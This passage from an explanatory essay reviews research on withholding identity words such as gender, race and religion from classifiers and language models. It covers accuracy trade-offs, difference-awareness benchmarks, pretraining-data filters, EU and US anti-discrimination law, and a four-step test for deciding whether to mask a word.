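The accuracy losses are small partly because the researchers limited them. Yin and colleagues kept training while accuracy stayed above 98% of the maximum, and 98% of 77.9% is 76.3%, the accuracy they report for RoBERTa. Orgad and Belinkov set their limit at 95%. It is more useful to compare how far the gap fell within the allowed loss, and by that measure *MABR* is clearly ahead on these tweets.

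Neither study compared its method with masking on the tweets, where a word list could not have removed the dialect. Orgad and Belinkov made that comparison on the online biographies, again with a balanced test set. With BERT, deleting names and gender words lowered accuracy in predicting occupations from 86.4% to 86.3% and the typical gap from 13.6 to 12.3 points. BLIND lowered accuracy to 82.6%, with a gap of 13.7 points. Where a list can cover the main identity terms, deleting them may narrow the gap more and reduce accuracy less than a general search for shortcuts.

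### Large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have masked gender, race or religion in a large language model's input and then measured the accuracy of its sentiment or emotion labels. The closest test withheld politicians' names.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) took 450 sentences from European news, 150 each expressing a positive, neutral or negative view of a politician. They inserted each of 1,319 real names into every sentence and asked seven models, in six languages, what view the sentence expressed. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, which are now well behind the best available.

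A model that judges only the sentence should give the same answer for every name. To measure how far the answers varied, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of names that received a given label, and averaged it over the sentences. The entropy is zero if all the names receive the same label. If 90% of the names receive "positive" and 10% "neutral", it is 0.47 with base-2 logarithms.

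Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, politicians of the left and centre received more favourable labels than those of the right and far right, and larger models showed a stronger bias. The researchers then replaced each politician with a made-up person of the same gender, birth year and country. This made the answers more consistent, though not fully, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases.

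The rise in accuracy is consistent with the balanced design of the test set. Each name appeared in every sentence, so it carried no information about the correct label and could only cause errors. In real news, a politician's name may help predict an article's tone, and withholding it could then lower measured accuracy. The experiment also deliberately kept cues to gender and nationality, so it did not measure how removing them would affect accuracy.

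*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* tested six models on captions describing a woman, a man or a person of unstated gender. The models labeled 1,000 captions of each kind, choosing from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini chose 4,610 labels in total for women, 4,553 for men and 4,575 for people of unstated gender, so removing gender did not noticeably reduce the number of emotions it named. The researchers compared the labels only with each other, so we don't know whether removing gender made them less accurate.

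They also tried to reduce gender bias in a Mistral model while keeping the gender words. They concluded that instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning were not enough, and that a meaningful reduction required fine-tuning on pairs of captions with the same emotions for both genders. But their measure found little bias to reduce. Across the six unmodified models, four of 155 comparisons between women and men were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. The comparisons used total counts for each emotion, so differences on individual captions could have cancelled out.

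Newer work focuses on how to mask a prompt without damaging it. *COFT* (2026) runs a model on the original prompt and on a masked copy, and compares the results at each step as the model generates text. It replaces each token of an identity term with a placeholder, so every other word keeps its position. *COFT* avoids deleting the term because that changes the grammar, and avoids swapping it for another because that introduces a different identity.

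In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), a model selects the identity details needed to answer a question, then rewrites the question without the others. The rewritten questions mostly agreed with human judgements, but the model sometimes removed a detail that the answer depended on, or kept an irrelevant one because it was close to the topic. The study covered general questions, so it doesn't estimate the effect on accuracy in sentiment or emotion tasks.

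Masking may affect accuracy differently here than in the BERT experiments, because a model that works from a prompt alone has not trained on the skewed examples and so has not learned their shortcut. Masking would then reduce accuracy less on skewed test data and restore less of it on balanced data. It could still reduce bias from pretraining, but it would also damage the meaning of the text, which a more capable model might or might not recover from context. Measuring these effects would take little more than a few thousand labelled texts, a word list and two runs of the same model.

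## When the model needs the identity words

Masking can hide what a classifier is supposed to detect. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. If a placeholder replaces "women", the insult disappears, leaving nothing for a content filter to flag. This probably helps explain why masking made Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier miss more hateful posts on a white supremacist forum, errors that harm the groups masking was meant to protect.

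### Questions whose answers differ by group

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups, so nobody can answer them if the group is masked. The American military draft has applied to men but not to women. A synagogue looking for a director may limit its search to Reform Jews. A shop that bans headwear can turn away someone in a baseball cap but may have to make an exception for someone in a hijab.

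Wang and colleagues use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to treat groups differently where there is good reason to. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They also divided benchmark questions into three kinds:

- Descriptive questions ask about facts, such as which of two countries has a larger share of Christians.
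- Normative questions depend on a value, such as which of two assumptions about a person would do more harm.
- Correlation questions leave open whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. An example is asking a model to complete "The woman worked as...".

The remedy depends on the kind of question. Better information can correct a descriptive answer, but a normative answer can count as wrong only after someone states and defends a value. Wang and colleagues left out correlation questions because such questions don't specify enough to have a correct answer.

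Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, covering religion, occupations, American law and asylum, and four are normative, covering harmful assumptions, harmful statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The correct answer is one of the groups in half of each set and the third option in the other half.

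Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks a group, and W the number on which it picks a group when it should have treated both alike. With 1,000 questions of each type, the two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

Guessing scores a third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always picked a group, and picked the correct one whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that always treated the groups alike would score 0 for difference awareness but answer half of all the questions correctly. A model can do little better than that when both groups are masked.

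Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The descriptive results are the more persuasive evidence. In the affirmative action questions, the correct answer is to favour Black Americans for well-paid jobs in which they are under-represented, a policy many people reject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and advise users to choose the question sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

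### What happens when a prompt asks for fairness

The researchers also tried four common debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Another told the model to answer as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the question, which is an instruction to practice unawareness.

Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. The exception was asylum, perhaps because the prompts discouraged the models from denying asylum to both groups. Some factual answers changed too. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

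In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the normative half with newer models. The table shows difference awareness before and after a follow-up prompt, averaged over three different follow-ups. One of the three only repeated the question, so the average may understate the effect of asking for an unbiased answer.

| Questions about | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
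|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 1% | 42% → 21% | 38% → 41% |
| Harmful statements | 27% → 12% | 50% → 33% | 13% → 49% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 25% | 29% → 27% | 12% → 7% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 12% | 63% → 37% | 56% → 39% |

The follow-up lowered all the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi but raised two of GLM's four scores. The models had to answer with a single token, so these figures don't show how they would do if they could reason before answering.

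Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. To correct this, they have the model first decide whether group membership matters to the question, then answer it. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

However, the models then singled out groups too often. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it actually mattered in 50%. Its difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, barely more than it would have scored by always treating the groups alike. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, accuracy reached 86%, so the main difficulty on this set was deciding when the group mattered. On the questions about harmful statements,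 supplying that step made almost no difference.

All of these scores depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness score on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 versions of the prompt, so comparing scores within one study is safer than relying on any single score.

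Training can help more than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised a small Llama 3 model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. They also found that improving accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful, so they added a stage to find and repair the harmful ones.

### A model that stops reading "black" as a race

A model can also fail to register identity when the identity words are left in the text. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of alignment, the later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, using 9,232 prompts of two types. In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they only asked it to pair "black"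 and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, it raised the share of answers linking "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% that random pairing would give. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model made these links in only 38.5% of answers.

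To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied the 8-billion-parameter version's activations for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model favoured colour about as strongly as it did when the original prompt explicitly described the words as colours. The unaligned model hardly favoured either meaning. The researchers' explanation is that a model that doesn't register race doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

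The researchers then strengthened the aligned model's representation of race. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the implicit bias figure from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races lowered it to 42.4% and also reduced explicit bias. However, some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning.

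If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but it gives weaker evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant. They also tested only two ambiguous words, in one family of models. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by removing information about race from the model's activations. Both results can be right, because the job applications contained realistic signals of identity rather than a word with two meanings.

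### Word lists and pretraining data

Developers have also withheld words on a far larger scale, by filtering the web text on which language models train. In the best-known case, Google researchers building the C4 collection for their T5 model discarded every page that contained any term from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, traced the list to a tool that kept offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex" as well as slurs for gay and Black people.

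A filter like this can't distinguish an insult from a page on sexual health or a discussion in which people reclaim a slur. It therefore discards some harmless text about a group, the kind that Dixon and colleagues had to add to weaken the link between "gay" and toxicity. Dodge and colleagues examined whether the list removed a disproportionate share of pages that mentioned minorities or used non-white dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that Dodge and colleagues found filtering was associated with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

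Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They identified the people named in each text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata. "Postcolonial" in their study includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. For each of four filters, the table shows the share of sentences mentioning each group that the filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
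|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men, but women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to an estimated 21.2%. The filters that compared pages with a model of good writing removed far more text, and they removed more of the mentions of men. Since a Wikidata lookup misses private individuals, the study can't show how filtering affects text written by or about ordinary members of a minority.

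It is hard to check what developers do now. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers don't release their filters. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, describes the filters only as heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content.

### Why the auditor still needs group labels

Stranisci and Hardmeier could compare the filters only because they had labelled each named person by gender and origin. An auditor who measures gaps between groups needs such labels too. The usual solution is to store them where the auditor can read them but the model can't.

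European data protection law makes this difficult because it gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act makes an exception in *Article 4a*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The same exception applies to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias.

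All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
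- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give an outside auditor a labelled test set, and the deletion rule may force a company to collect labels again after retraining. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit for gender bias doesn't need this exception, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

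In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. An audit does carry a risk, because a list of employees' religions or sexual orientations could be used to harm those employees.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law has long recognised both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants.

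Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, now sets out three steps for an impact claim:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

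Withholding identity words mainly helps answer a claim of disparate treatment. A résumé classifier that never receives an applicant's sex can still reject more women because of proxies, and applicants can challenge that outcome with a disparate impact claim. Accuracy figures matter at the third step of such a claim. Deleting names and pronouns from the online biographies narrowed the gender gap with almost no loss of accuracy. If that held for a real hiring tool, a rejected applicant could argue that deletion was the equally effective alternative.

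The federal government now opposes discrimination claims based on unequal effects alone. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that such liability is unconstitutional. In its view, a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose for its practice.

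The opinion binds federal agencies, though it is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had already told its investigators in September 2025 to close pending disparate-impact cases (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). But the three steps remain in the statute, and Ogletree Deakins point out that an agency can't repeal them.

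Other areas of law have changed further. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* describes a November 2025 proposal to remove it from lending rules.

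Group labels are still useful to an American employer, since even the June opinion treats disparities as possible evidence of intent. Acting on those disparities is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. Separate score cut-offs for each group, which worked well for Lamba and colleagues, would use race or sex openly in hiring. The June opinion goes further, treating even a neutral change as discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that might cover masking a proxy for race.

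### The case for leaving the words out

Defenders of unawareness can point to these rulings. An employer may not reject someone for being Muslim, and the simplest way to keep a model from doing so is to remove the word. The Office of Legal Counsel refers to a "color-blind Constitution", and under that reading a company that withholds race faces less legal risk than one that adjusts its scores by race.

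Unawareness is also easy to check. An inspector can search the input for listed words in minutes, whereas the question of when groups deserve different treatment is hard to settle. Wang and colleagues concede that this ease of checking is one reason the approach dominates. The check covers only the input, but if it finds none of the listed words, they cannot have directly affected the decision.

The experiments on difference awareness also support the defenders of unawareness. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged difference awareness. As it rose, contextual awareness generally fell, meaning that the models often treated groups differently where they should not have.

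Ordinary training can add unwanted sensitivity too. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. The resulting model was even-handed but not very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the replies and training favours those with high scores. The replies became more helpful but also differed more by race and gender, even on requests where neither mattered. This happened partly because the scoring model tended to score the same reply higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. Training on pairs of prompts reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it.

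These arguments for withholding identity words are strongest when a model makes decisions about people, such as whom to interview, and much weaker when it classifies what people have written about a group. For example, a ban on rejecting applicants because they are Muslim does not justify hiding the word "Muslim" from a hate speech filter.

### A test for a single word

Whether to withhold a word therefore depends on the task. Demir and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the correct response should stay the same when the group changes, must change, or could reasonably do either. A developer can ask much the same about a word, in four steps:

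1. **Does the law forbid the decision to depend on this attribute?** If so, withhold the word from the model, keep group labels separately for the audit where the law allows, and go to step 4.
2. **Does the correct label depend on the word?** Take about 100 texts that contain it, and have one set of people label the originals and another set label masked copies. If the labels differ more often than two sets of people would on identical texts, leave the word in. Reduce the bias another way, for example by adding harmless examples or using a mild pairing penalty.
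3. **Does the word change the model's output when it shouldn't?** Run a word-swap test on texts whose correct label stays the same. If the scores hardly move, masking has little to offer.
4. **Does masking narrow the group gaps?** Compare error rates on the same balanced test set before and after. If the gaps stay the same or widen, restore the word, unless step 1 rules that out. In that case, look for proxies.

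A toxicity filter keeps "gay" at step 2, because many insults make no sense without it. A résumé screener removes "she" at step 1. In a hotel review, "woman" moves past step 2, because praise for the pool means the same thing whoever writes it, so the last two steps determine whether to mask the word. In the invented hotel reviews, masking passes step 4 in the original version but fails it in the version where "woman" offsets the penalty for "hairdryer".
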